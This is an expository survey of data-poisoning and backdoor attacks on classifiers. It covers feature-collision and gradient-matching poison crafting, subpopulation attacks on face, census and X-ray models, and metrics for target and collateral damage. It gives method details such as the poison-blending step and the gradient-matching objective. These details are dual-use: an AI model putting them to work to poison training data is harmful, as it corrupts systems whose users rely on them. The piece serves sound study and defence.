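Training can change the label of an unusual fish without changing the labels of typical fish. Suppose a classifier has two features and weights (1, 0), so an image's score is its first feature, and a positive score means "dog". Most fish have a first feature near −5 and a second feature near 0. Training then changes the weights to (1, 0.42), a turn of about 23 degrees. A typical fish at (−5, 0.5) goes from a score of −5 to about −4.8 and is still labeled a fish. An unusual fish at (−1, 3) goes from −1 to about 0.26 and is labeled a dog. The turn changes the score much only when the second feature is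 far from 0.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves the extreme case for linear classifiers, in which the poison does no collateral damage. If clean data have no component in the poison's direction, training in effect produces a classifier with two separate parts, one learned from the clean data and one from the poison. The second part has no effect on clean inputs, so the poisoned classifier labels them as the pristine one does. The attack is a backdoor, in which the attacker later adds a component in the poison's direction to an input, and Mallory can't alter the fish image this way.

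The attacker may be able to change the target's label with little effect on other images. The 1,800 clean training images span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions of feature space, which leaves at least 248 directions that they don't constrain. A new photograph, such as the target, probably has a small part of its features in those directions, and the poison copies the target's. The classifier can then fit the poison by changing weights that affect the target's classification but hardly affect that of other images. Koh and Liang saw something similar in their attack, which moved the training image in a direction where the data vary little. Neither study tested whether this explains the small loss of accuracy in the dog-and-fish experiment.

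The 23 degrees may also overstate the effect of the poison, because each last layer started from random weights. When many solutions fit the data, two training runs on the same clean images could end at different solutions. Shafahi and colleagues don't report the angle between two classifiers trained on only clean images.

### Retraining the whole network

When Alice retrains all the layers, f changes too, and a single poison image fails. Shafahi and colleagues showed this on a small CIFAR-10 network with 74.5% accuracy, using a frog as the base image and an airplane as the target. The poison exploits flaws in the network's early layers that give the altered frog features like the airplane's. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrects those flaws, so its features move back toward those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stay where they were.

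To prevent this, Mallory blends a faint copy of the target into each base image before she optimises it:

b ← 0.3t + 0.7b.

She also uses about 50 poison images, each made from a different base. The network then has difficulty learning features that separate all of them from the target, so when it moves the poison images back to their own class, it often moves the target too. In a test on one airplane, removing any one of the blending, the variety of base images or the optimisation made the attack fail.

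With 50 poison images, 0.1% of the training set, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. That figure comes from 30 attempts, so its margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. When the goal was to have airplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Mallory did not need to control the training batches, a requirement the group had criticized in StingRay.

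The decision boundary in the last layer turned by only fractions of a degree in these attacks, so the angle is a poor guide to whether an attack works. Shafahi and colleagues do not report accuracy after poisoning for these attacks, so their conclusion that the attacks do not harm accuracy on other inputs is based on figures from the dog-and-fish test, where the network could fit the poison in a very different way.

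### How well the results held up

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2020) repeated the whole-network attack with 50 poison images and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Each rate in the table comes from 100 attacks with random targets and classes.

| Set-up | Success rate of feature collision |
|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% |
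| Normalised images with random crops and flips, Adam optimiser | 42% |
| The same, with SGD as the optimiser | 51% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, as the victim | 4% |
| Each colour value changed by at most 8 steps out of 255 | 7% |
| ResNet-18 first trained on a different data set, CIFAR-100 | 16% |
| Target mirrored left to right after the attack | 7% |

The success rate in the first row is higher than any in the original study. Even when the goal was to have airplanes classified as frogs, Schwarzschild and colleagues succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 53% in the original study. They retrained for 20 rounds instead of 10, which may have made the poison more effective.

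They conclude that networks trained with SGD, the more common optimiser for such networks, are much harder to poison, but their own figures for feature collision don't support this. That attack succeeded no less often with SGD than with Adam once both used normalised, randomly cropped and flipped images, so the image processing probably caused most of the drop in its success rate. The limit on colour changes also matters because some of the original "clean-label" images were visibly distorted, and one poisoned cat was unrecognisable.

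The size of the training set also affected success rates, even with the share of poison images fixed at 1%. Feature collision succeeded 46% of the time with 5 poison images among 500 and 78% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The success rate of a rival attack, Convex Polytope, fell from 100% to 26% over the same range. The percentage of poison images alone is therefore a poor predictor of an attack's success.

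Schwarzschild and colleagues' standard benchmark froze a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poison. Feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 7% when she did not. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so this last layer had 5,120 weights, again more than the number of training images. Having enough weights to fit the poison was evidently not sufficient for the attack to succeed. The attacker also has to bring the poison close to the target, which is probably harder with small images and a strict limit on changes. Random cropping and flipping also shift the poison's features during training.

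An attacker who knew the network raised the rate to 93% by using 250 poison images, as many as the base class contains. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who owned one website would therefore control far fewer images than a whole class contains.

Feature collision succeeded in four of 300 attempts against networks trained from scratch with 500 poison images, while Witches' Brew, which doesn't rely on fixed features, had a 26% success rate. According to Huang and colleagues, feature collision mostly failed because it needs a feature extractor that the attacker knows and that changes little after the poison is added.

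The benchmark did not measure collateral damage. The paper reports the accuracy of clean networks and the success rates of attacks, but not accuracy after poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues' public leaderboard lists only success rates, so PDR cannot be computed from either source. The mirrored targets provide only indirect evidence that the poison affected few other images, as the other views of the car did for Witches' Brew.

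### Newer tests

Later studies that adapted the benchmark did report accuracy. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tested feature collision on CIFAR-10 with transfer learning. Without a defence, it succeeded in 99% or 69% of attacks when the attacker knew the network and in 10% or 2.5% when she did not, depending on how they limited the changes to the images. They also ran four other attacks on the known network, including two backdoors. Success rates ranged from 1% to 100%, but accuracy always stayed between 93.2% and 93.7%. Accuracy was no lower after attacks that worked than after those that failed, which suggests that successful poisoning did little damage to other decisions.

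The 2026 tests of SAGE, the defence that starts from a few confirmed poison images, show the same pattern. When Han and colleagues raised the limit on colour changes from 8 to 16 to 22 steps, the success rate of feature collision against undefended networks rose from 15% to 25% to 35%. Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poison images in feature space so that no single image has to collide with it, succeeded at least 95% of the time at all three limits. Accuracy was about 94.6% after either attack.

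Neither study reports the accuracy of the same network retrained without poison, so these comparisons would not reveal a drop in accuracy common to all the attacks. Although its conditions were favourable, the dog-and-fish experiment does report accuracy both with and without poison.

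## When the target is a group rather than one input

Mallory may want the classifier to fail on a whole kind of input, such as every hiking app in a store or every truck that passes a sensor. The poison then has to work on inputs she has never seen. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes such attacks and measures the attacker's two goals separately, which the performance drop ratio (PDR) doesn't do.

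### Two goals, two sets of inputs

Jagielski and colleagues use a filter function F to divide all possible inputs in two. F(x) is 1 for members of the group that Mallory wants to damage and 0 for everything else. With h* as the pristine classifier and h as the poisoned one, they define

target damage = error of h on the group − error of h* on the group,

collateral damage = error of h outside the group − error of h* outside the group.

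They measure both on held-out test inputs. Other kinds of poisoning fit the same scheme with a different choice of inputs:

| Attack | Inputs to damage | Inputs to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | All inputs | None |
| Single target | The target | All other inputs |
| Backdoor | Inputs with the attacker's trigger | All inputs without it |
| Group | All members of the group, seen or unseen | Everything outside the group |

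The PDR puts all test inputs into one average. If the group makes up a share b of the test data, T is the target damage and C the collateral damage, then

PDR = 1 − (bT + (1 − b)C) / accuracy of h*.

Suppose the group is 1% of the test data and the pristine classifier is 90% accurate. An attack that lowers accuracy on the group by 60 percentage points, and has no effect on the rest of the data, lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points. A failed attack that leaves the group's accuracy unchanged but lowers accuracy on the rest by 0.6 points reduces overall accuracy by almost the same amount, so the PDR is about 0.993 in both cases.

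Separate measures solve this problem, although each is still a net figure in which gains can cancel losses.

### Attacks on photographs and faces

In these experiments, Mallory doesn't have Alice's training data, but she has a separate data set from the same source. If it records attributes such as age or race, she can use those to pick a group. Otherwise she runs her examples through a surrogate network and sorts them into 100 clusters by how similarly the network represents them. She then takes examples from the chosen group, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training set. Mallory has to control the labels of her examples, so this is not clean-label poisoning.

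The table shows the results for two large image networks when Mallory adds as many poison examples as the group has members. One network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other classifies faces from the UTKFace collection as male or female.

| | CIFAR-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poison | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| Target damage, worst-hit group | 73.8 points | 50 points |
| Mean target damage, five worst-hit groups | 61.6 points | 38.5 points |
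| Mean collateral damage in those five attacks | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |

The attack used 126 poison images against the worst-hit CIFAR-10 group, about 0.5% of the training set, and 29 against the worst-hit group of faces in UTKFace, about 0.4%. Jagielski and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as an error of 74%, but in their detailed results they report this figure as the rise in error, so the error itself was probably higher. Outside the five groups, accuracy fell to roughly 85% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on UTKFace.

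The loss of 2.9 points outside the group affects far more people than the loss of 38.5 points inside it. The five groups of faces had about 38 members each among Mallory's 7,000 images. If they were equally common in the test set of 6,054, each had about 33 members there, and the attack caused about 13 more of them to be misclassified. It did the same to about 175 of the roughly 6,020 people outside the group. The average attack therefore harmed about 13 people outside the group for every member it harmed. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 130 images outside the group and 45 inside. Chance in training may explain part of the loss outside the group. In one test on film reviews, accuracy outside the group rose by 0.29 points after the attack, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but 2.9 points is ten times as much.

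These are also the worst results among 100 clusters, many of them small enough for luck to affect their ranking. When Mallory formed her clusters with a different type of network from Alice's, the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups lost about 16 points instead of 62.

Accuracy usually fell less for groups that Mallory chose by recorded attributes than for clusters, but it still fell sharply for some of them. Accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over fell from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 percentage points when they were the target. In a test that predicted income from census data, accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

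### Classifiers that decide group by group

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that no automatic defence can protect a certain kind of classifier. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The inputs fall into k groups that don't overlap, and the classifier can tell which group an input belongs to.
- There are only two labels.
- The classifier gives a whole group one label, the most common one among that group's training examples, and ignores all other groups.

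Suppose the smallest group consists of 40 hiking apps, all labelled "benign". Mallory adds 40 copies labelled "malicious". The learning algorithm now has 40 examples of each label and can't tell which are genuine, so it can only guess. One more copy gives Mallory the majority. The smallest of k groups can't contain more than n/k of the n training examples, so the attack needs fewer copies as the data become more diverse. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from the smallest group to any group.

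Under these assumptions the collateral damage is zero, because the labels of one group have no effect on another. Real neural networks satisfy the assumptions only partly. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero even when the poison examples outnumbered its members two to one, and the attacks did harm other inputs. Alice can also still defend against the attack under the theorem, since a person who inspects a few of the apps can tell which labels are true.

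The automatic defences that Jagielski and colleagues tested gave mixed results. One, TRIM, repeatedly removes the training examples that the classifier fits worst. It eliminated the 48 points of damage to one group of faces, but damage to another group rose from 24 points to 26. TRIM can increase the damage when the poison outnumbers the genuine examples in a group, because the classifier then fits the genuine ones worse and TRIM removes them. Another defence, activation clustering, found every poison face in one test but also discarded so many genuine ones that the training set shrank by a quarter. Damage to the target group fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8, and accuracy outside the group was 3.8 points lower.

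### Which groups are easiest to damage

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, counted the poison examples needed to make a linear classifier misclassify half of a group. They attacked 2,736 groups in census data, where the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Neither the size of a group nor the classifier's accuracy on it predicted this number well. A better predictor was how much worse the classifier had to do on the rest of the data to get the group wrong. To estimate this, they built classifiers that got the group wrong and measured how much worse these fitted the clean data than the classifier trained without poison did. The smaller the difference, the less poison the attack needed.

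*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive presentation of the same research, compares an attack on people who had never married with one on divorced craft and repair workers. Before poisoning, the classifier was right about everyone in both groups. The attack on the never-married group took 1,490 poison examples, and the attack on the divorced workers took 281. Plots of artificial data with two features show why groups can differ like this. A group at the edge of its class is easy to separate from the rest, but the boundary can't reach a group in the middle without also misclassifying its neighbours.

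Mallory's two goals therefore tend to favour the same groups. The groups she can damage with little effect on others also need the least poison. Shafahi and colleagues made a similar argument about single targets when they recommended choosing outliers.

Rose and colleagues tested only linear classifiers. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 attacks, mostly on neural networks, and found that larger networks were more vulnerable. The difference was greatest for medium-sized groups. One such group was 314 harmless online comments that mentioned Buddhists. When they reversed two thirds of the group's training labels, the smallest language model's accuracy on the group fell by 2 points and a larger model's fell by 82. Accuracy fell by only 4 points on average for the smallest groups of comments, and it fell sharply for the largest groups regardless of model size.

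Group size seems to matter in one study but not the other, probably because they set the amount of poison differently. Gupta and colleagues always changed the same share of a group's labels, so larger groups received more poison. They also found that small groups resist poisoning, whereas Jagielski and colleagues damaged clusters of only a few dozen faces. The way the groups were formed may explain this difference. A surrogate network formed the face clusters from its own features, while a small group that people define by topic or appearance may be scattered across a network's feature space, leaving no single region to relabel.

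### How little a damaged group moves the average

If an attack does no collateral damage, overall accuracy falls by bT, the group's share multiplied by the damage to it. The group can't lose more accuracy than it had, so

drop in accuracy ≤ b × accuracy of h* on the group ≤ b.

If a classifier fails on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the test data, this lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. If Alice tests on 1,000 inputs and measures an accuracy of 90%, her 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points. The classifier could fail completely on any group below that share, and she could not distinguish the drop in accuracy from chance variation in the choice of test inputs. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) describes the same effect in image generators, where an overall quality score across C classes dilutes the damage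 to one class by a factor of C.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies the bound to a network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data are about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. The attacker, who can edit the label files, relabels 48 trucks as "car". That is 0.5% of all recordings but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Over three training runs, the poisoned network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

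An unchanged accuracy is within the bound, but it is less damage than the attack should have caused. If the pristine network had recognised every truck, the loss would have been

0.027 × 95.7 ≈ 2.6 percentage points,

and accuracy would have fallen to about 85%. There are two ways to explain why it didn't. The poisoned network may have improved on other vehicles by the same amount, for instance because it stopped mistaking cars for trucks. Or the pristine network may have recognised few trucks in the first place. Dahme reports that it called almost no trucks "car", but not how many it called "truck", and it could have taken them for buses or trams.

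It's unclear from the published figures how well the attack worked. A network that always answered "car" would be right 84.4% of the time, and the pristine network was only 3.2 points better, so it may have done poorly on the rarer vehicles. If it already misclassified most trucks, many of the attack's apparent successes wouldn't count, because the usual definition requires the pristine classifier to get the target right. The strongest version of the attack is also in doubt because it supposedly relabelled 192 training trucks, more than the training set contains.

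The bound limits only the loss from the trucks themselves. An attack that also harms the recognition of buses can cause a larger loss, contrary to Dahme's statement that the bound holds for any attack method. Dahme's advice to check the results for each class is still sound, because a network that labels 95.7% of trucks "car" would fail such a check.

### One object from many angles

A physical object is an intermediate case between a single input and a group, because a camera can record it from many angles. The earlier tests with a car showed that poison made from one photograph rarely works on photographs from other angles. Chen and colleagues therefore define the target as all possible views of the object. Mallory tries to minimise the classifier's average loss on those views, calculated with the wrong label, although she has photographs of only a few.

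Chen and colleagues start from Witches' Brew, an attack that alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. They found that matching the direction is not enough. The network already classifies the original images well, so training on them produces only small changes, which the clean data can easily outweigh. Their version also matches the size of the change.

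They tested it on 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full turn. Mallory had ten photographs of the car and altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. On four types of network, 76% to 90% of the remaining photographs received the label she wanted, compared with about 1% or less without poison. Witches' Brew itself reached 30% to 82% with the same ten photographs, so much of the improvement over the earlier test probably came from having more views. With other objects, and with changes in background and lighting, the new method succeeded on 55% of photographs. When the target was a whole species of bird instead of one object, it succeeded on 51% to 71%.

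Accuracy on the ordinary validation images fell by at most 0.3 points, or 30 images in 10,000. Even if all 30 were cars, the net loss would be 3% of the 1,000 cars in such a set. The wrong label thus seems to have spread across views of the target car without spreading to most other cars, though gains on some images may hide losses on others. The PDR can't measure this attack's success because the photographs of the target car come from a separate collection, not the test set.

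Compressing the training images as JPEG files reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to almost zero, but also lowered accuracy from 92% to 83.6%. Storing them with fewer shades of colour was a better compromise, with a 2.5% success rate and 89.3% accuracy. Each defence caused far more wrong decisions for Alice's users than the attack had.

### Who the bystanders are

An attack on a group harms every member, rather than only Bob, the developer of a single app. This includes people who join the group after the attack and whom Mallory has never heard of. Perhaps none of them will notice, because each sees only one wrong decision and has no reason to connect it with the others. But if the group belongs to Mallory herself, such as a family of malware, the harm again falls on the people the detector protects.

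An attack on one group can also harm groups that resemble it. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked a network that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They targeted 17 groups of patients, defined by age and sex, one at a time, and relabelled X-rays with such signs as normal. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also made the network miss more cases among those aged 40 to 60. An attack on female patients under 20 affected male patients of the same age more than the intended group, although the small number of young patients makes this result uncertain.

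Kulkarni and colleagues then tested the poisoned networks on X-rays from two other collections, and the bias against patients aged 60 to 80 persisted. This age group made up 23% of the original data but about 40% of the other collections. The share b in the bound is the group's share of Alice's test set, so a group that barely affects her test score can be a much larger part of the population the classifier is later used on.

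Defences can also harm small groups. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested EPIc, which removes training examples that differ from the rest, since these may be poison. Genuine examples from rare groups also differ from the rest, so EPIc can remove them too. In a test of classifying people in photographs as blond or not, blond men were the rarest group. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 40.5% with EPIc, and 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing examples of the rare group. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases. Other methods try to help rare groups by giving extra weight to examples that are difficult for the network to classify, but this can strengthen the poison. In one test with a backdoor, such a method raised the attack's success rate from 0.3% to 97.7%.

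## Which targets can be forced: 72,000 attacks on CIFAR-10

Some groups, like some single images, take far more poison to damage than others. Researchers usually draw targets at random and report the average success rate, such as StingRay's 70%. In the September 2026 revision of their study, Xu and colleagues argue that such averages are misleading because they mix easy targets with hard ones.

Early papers often tested only one pair of classes, for example by trying to get airplanes labelled "frog". Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rates changed greatly when they drew the classes at random, so they recommended random draws.

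### Gradient matching

Most of the attacks in the study use gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*. Mallory makes poison images that affect training as the target t would if she could add it with the wrong label y_d. To do this, she compares gradients, which show how training on an image would change the network's parameters.

She takes images that really belong to the class y_d and changes their pixels slightly. Writing xᵢ for an original image and Δᵢ for her change to it, she minimises

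1 − cos(∇ℓ(t, y_d), Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, y_d)).

The result is 0 when the summed gradient of the poison points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target, and 1 when the two are at right angles. Feature collision matches only the features just before the last layer, but this formula covers the parameters of every layer, so the attack can work when Alice trains a network from scratch.

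Mallory needs one clean network, whose parameters she holds fixed. Geiping and colleagues ran 250 rounds of changes from each of eight random starting points and kept the set of poison images that matched best. In each round they also shifted, cropped or mirrored the images at random, because Alice will probably do the same during training. Without this step, the success rate against such training was 33% instead of 91%.

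They also proved that if the angle between the two gradients stays below 90 degrees and the training steps are small enough, every step brings the network closer to giving the target the wrong label. Mallory matches the gradients on only one network, so they may not stay aligned while Alice trains another, but they did in the training run that Geiping and colleagues measured.

### What an average of 79% hides

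Xu and colleagues took the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to force each of the nine wrong labels on each of them, 900 attacks in all. The budget was 1% of the training set, or 500 images. They tried every attack on eight networks with different random starting values and recorded how many of the networks gave the airplane the desired label.

The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attacks varied widely: 58.67% worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked on three at most (a success rate below 40%). Chance can't explain this spread. If every attack had a 79% chance of working on each network, only about 15% would work on all eight and about 1% on three or fewer.

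Some of the variation may come from the poison rather than the target. Geiping and colleagues made one set of poison images per attack and trained all eight networks on it, so a badly made set would fail repeatedly whatever the target. If Xu and colleagues did the same, their figures include this effect.

Small tests are unreliable because attacks vary so much in difficulty. Geiping and colleagues had already noted that some targets are easier than others, but they averaged over only ten random cases because each case requires making new poison and training new networks. A random sample of ten from the 900 attacks on airplanes would contain none of the hardest 17% about one time in seven.

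Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets because security is about the worst case. But the hardest target is the worst case for Mallory, whereas Alice's worst case is the target that is easiest to force. Their practical advice does account for this difference, since they tell people who evaluate attacks to use the hardest images and people who defend classifiers to protect the easiest.

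### Ergodic prediction accuracy

To find both kinds of image without running an attack, Xu and colleagues look at how consistently clean networks recognise an image during training. They train M networks for N epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data, and check each network's answer after every epoch. The ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, is the share of correct answers:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{f_{m,n}(t) = y_t},

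where f_{m,n} is network m after epoch n, and the term in the sum is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Alice trains two networks for five epochs each. The first misclassifies a photograph of a dog after epoch 1 and then gets it right four times. The second gets it wrong twice and then right three times. Seven of the ten predictions are correct, so the EPA is 0.7, although both finished networks recognise the dog.

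Xu and colleagues had 4,000 predictions for each test image, one from each of 100 networks at each of 40 epochs. From each of the ten classes, they took the 50 images with the highest EPA (the most consistently recognised) and the 50 with the lowest. They tried to force each image into each of the nine wrong classes in turn, on eight networks, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For airplanes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA images. The other nine classes showed the same pattern.

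High-EPA images were harder targets and needed far more poison for a similar success rate. In a smaller test with ten images of each kind, attacks on low-EPA images succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1% (50 poison images). Attacks on high-EPA images succeeded 64% of the time with a budget of 1% and 73% with 5% (2,500 poison images).

### Why the pristine classifier has to be right

A low EPA can also mean that clean networks get the image wrong. One car had an EPA of 0.0275, meaning clean networks recognised it in only 110 of 4,000 checks. Attacks on it succeeded 98.61% of the time, but hardly any of them changed a correct answer. Clean networks misclassified about 173 of the 1,000 cats in the test set, so the 50 cats with the lowest EPA were probably almost all misclassified even without poison.

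Because of cases like these, an attack counts only if the pristine classifier labels the target correctly. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of backdoors, measures how often clean networks make mistakes that would otherwise be attributed to poison. Networks trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of dogs carrying the attacker's trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks carrying it as deer. A 6% success rate would therefore be good evidence that poisoning worked on the trucks, but no evidence that it worked on the dogs.

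In the CIFAR-10 study, a clean network already gave the desired label in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and label. This count must cover several networks, because a single network gives each of the 1,000 images only one label and could account for at most 1,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs when they compared desired labels, but they don't report removing them from the main test. Leaving them in would not explain the gap in that test. Even if all 1,135 involved low-EPA images, were spread evenly over the classes and always counted as successes, the remaining attacks on low-EPA airplanes would still have succeeded about 92% of the time.

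Removing those pairs is also less strict than the definition. If a clean network classifies an airplane as "ship" and Mallory wants "bird", the pair stays in, although the network misclassified the airplane even without poisoning.

Two of their other tests avoid the problem. One used transfer learning and included only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA images and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. In the other test, the attacker wanted airplanes labelled "bird", and clean networks recognised the lower-EPA airplanes with more than 98% confidence by the end of training. The success rates were 46.8% for high EPA and 90.5% for lower EPA. Consistency during training therefore seems to affect how easily an attacker can change a correct answer. The finished network's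 confidence did not indicate resistance to poisoning, since it was slightly higher for the airplanes that were easier to poison.

### Where EPA fails to predict success

EPA predicts attack success much less well for ordinary targets. For 200 random airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none, so differences in EPA account for about 2% of the variation in success. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, and EPA accounts for about 26% of the variation.

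The correlation can be weak and the gap in the main test large if EPA mainly identifies a small group of resistant images. In the test with the label "bird", the high-EPA airplanes had an average EPA of 0.9955. The easier ones averaged 0.9249, which most people would still call high, but attacks on them already succeeded about 90% of the time, leaving little room for success to rise at lower EPAs. On VGG-13, another type of network, gradient matching towards "bird" succeeded 22% of the time for high EPA, 78% for medium EPA and 100% for low EPA.

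EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Xu and colleagues attacked images from one class, using two different desired labels and a budget of 0.05%.

| Attack | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, label 1 | 66% | 84% | 25% |
| Gradient matching, label 2 | 78% | 94% | 53% |
| Bullseye Polytope, label 1 | 72% | 63% | 34% |
| Bullseye Polytope, label 2 | 59% | 69% | 75% |

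In three of the four rows, the images expected to be easiest to poison were the hardest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and the networks' predictions fluctuate a lot during training. They also used eight clean networks here instead of 100, which makes each EPA less precise.

EPA requires the true label, which Alice doesn't have for new inputs. Xu and colleagues suggest using the dominant prediction score instead, which is the share of predictions that match the most common one. For the 20% of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, the most common prediction was correct 99.55% of the time, compared with 80.24% over the whole test set. An image that networks consistently get wrong can also score high. With gradient matching, the correlation between this score and attack success was −0.095, which is not statistically distinguishable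 from zero in a sample of 200.

### Poisoning distance and the budget bound

EPA gives each image one number, but success also depends on the label Mallory wants. The poisoning distance δ takes this into account. Starting from a clean network with parameters w, Xu and colleagues compute the gradient g of the loss on the target with the desired label, and find the smallest single step that changes the answer:

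δ = min{η > 0 : f(t; w − ηg) = y_d}.

They double the step size until the network gives the desired label, then search between the last two values until they have δ to within 0.0001. Computing all nine distances for an image takes 1.3 seconds, while a gradient-matching experiment takes up to 1 hour 40 minutes. Although δ is called a distance, the parameters move by δ times the length of g, so two targets with the same δ can require parameter changes of different sizes.

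The other measure, τ, estimates how much poison it would take to hold the network at the changed parameters. Lu, Kamath and Yu derived it in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Training settles where the pushes from all training examples cancel out. At the changed parameters w′, the clean examples push the network back, and the poison has to push just as hard the other way. Since each poison example can push only so hard in the relevant direction, the budget must be at least

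τ = max{⟨w′, ḡ⟩ / K, 0},

where ḡ is the average gradient of the clean training examples at w′ and K depends only on the number of classes.

τ is a lower bound on the poison needed to reach one particular set of parameters. Many other sets also give the target the desired label, and some may need less poison, so an attack with a budget below τ could still succeed. Meeting the bound is necessary to reach those particular parameters but not sufficient, so a budget above τ may still be too small. The average values of τ in the study were between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the 1% that the attacks used.

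Both measures are moderately good at ranking attacks by difficulty. For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the desired label with the highest success rate to the one with the lowest. For airplanes, the success rates were 74% and 57%, the distances 0.105 and 0.119, and the bounds 0.19% and 0.24%, so both measures ranked the labels correctly. Each did so for eight of the ten classes, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 18. Xu and colleagues note that cats and dogs are hard to rank because their success rates hardly differ between labels. But both measures also failed for horses, where the rates were 87% and 69%. Within groups of images with similar EPA, δ and τ separated easy attacks from hard ones better than EPA did.

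### The collateral damage is unknown

The study did not measure collateral damage. Xu and colleagues report no accuracy for the poisoned networks, so readers cannot calculate a PDR. They assumed, without testing it, that targeted attacks have little effect on overall performance.

The best available evidence on gradient matching's collateral damage comes from Geiping and colleagues, who compared clean and poisoned networks in seven set-ups. With one surrogate network and eight restarts, accuracy on images other than the target was 92.22% without poison and 92.08% with it, a PDR of 0.998. Across all seven set-ups, accuracy dropped by an average of about 0.11 percentage points, or 11 more errors per 10,000 images. StingRay's average drop was about twenty times as large.

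Those figures are also averages over random targets. An airplane that every network recognises early in training probably resembles many other airplanes, so forcing a wrong label on it might affect more of them. If so, attacks on the hardest targets would also cause the most collateral damage, as Rose and colleagues' work on groups suggests. Xu and colleagues could have tested this by running their poisoned networks on the rest of the test set, which takes little time compared with training.

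### The fewest labels that could change one answer

For linear classifiers, robustness can be measured as the least tampering that would change a given prediction, whatever the attack. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only change training labels. It defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the label the attacker wants.

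In a simple example, a detector uses one feature, the number of permissions an app requests. The harmless training apps request 1, 2, 4 and 5 permissions, and the malicious ones request 8, 9 and 10. Bob's harmless app requests 3. Mallory can get Bob's app classified as malicious by relabelling the apps with 4 and 5 permissions as malicious, so that the boundary falls between 2 and 3. No single change is enough, so the robustness is 2. The attack also harms the developers of the two relabelled apps.

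Gupta and colleagues prove that finding this number is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large data set. They therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. Any set of changes that works for the whole data set also works for each part, so the sum can't exceed the true number. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train a classifier and count how many original labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels is one way to satisfy the definition, so the true number can't be higher than this count.

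In one example, changing two of roughly 1,400 training labels made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The average upper bound on the number of label changes needed for that data set was 10.8, less than 1% of the labels. For census data, the average upper bound was 2,542 of 80,136 labels, about 3%, but the average lower bound was 87, so the true number could be much smaller.

Alice's training may still produce the right answer when the robustness is low. In the permissions example, an app with 6 permissions has a robustness of 0, because a boundary between 5 and 6 fits every label. But a learning algorithm that puts the boundary halfway between the classes, at 6.5, would still classify the app as harmless. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels that their upper bound identified and retrained, the target received the desired label 17% of the time for the handwritten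 digits and 33% for the census data, but at least 93% of the time for eight of the other data sets. The robustness can also be too high, because if no linear classifier fits the clean labels, the count includes labels that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack.

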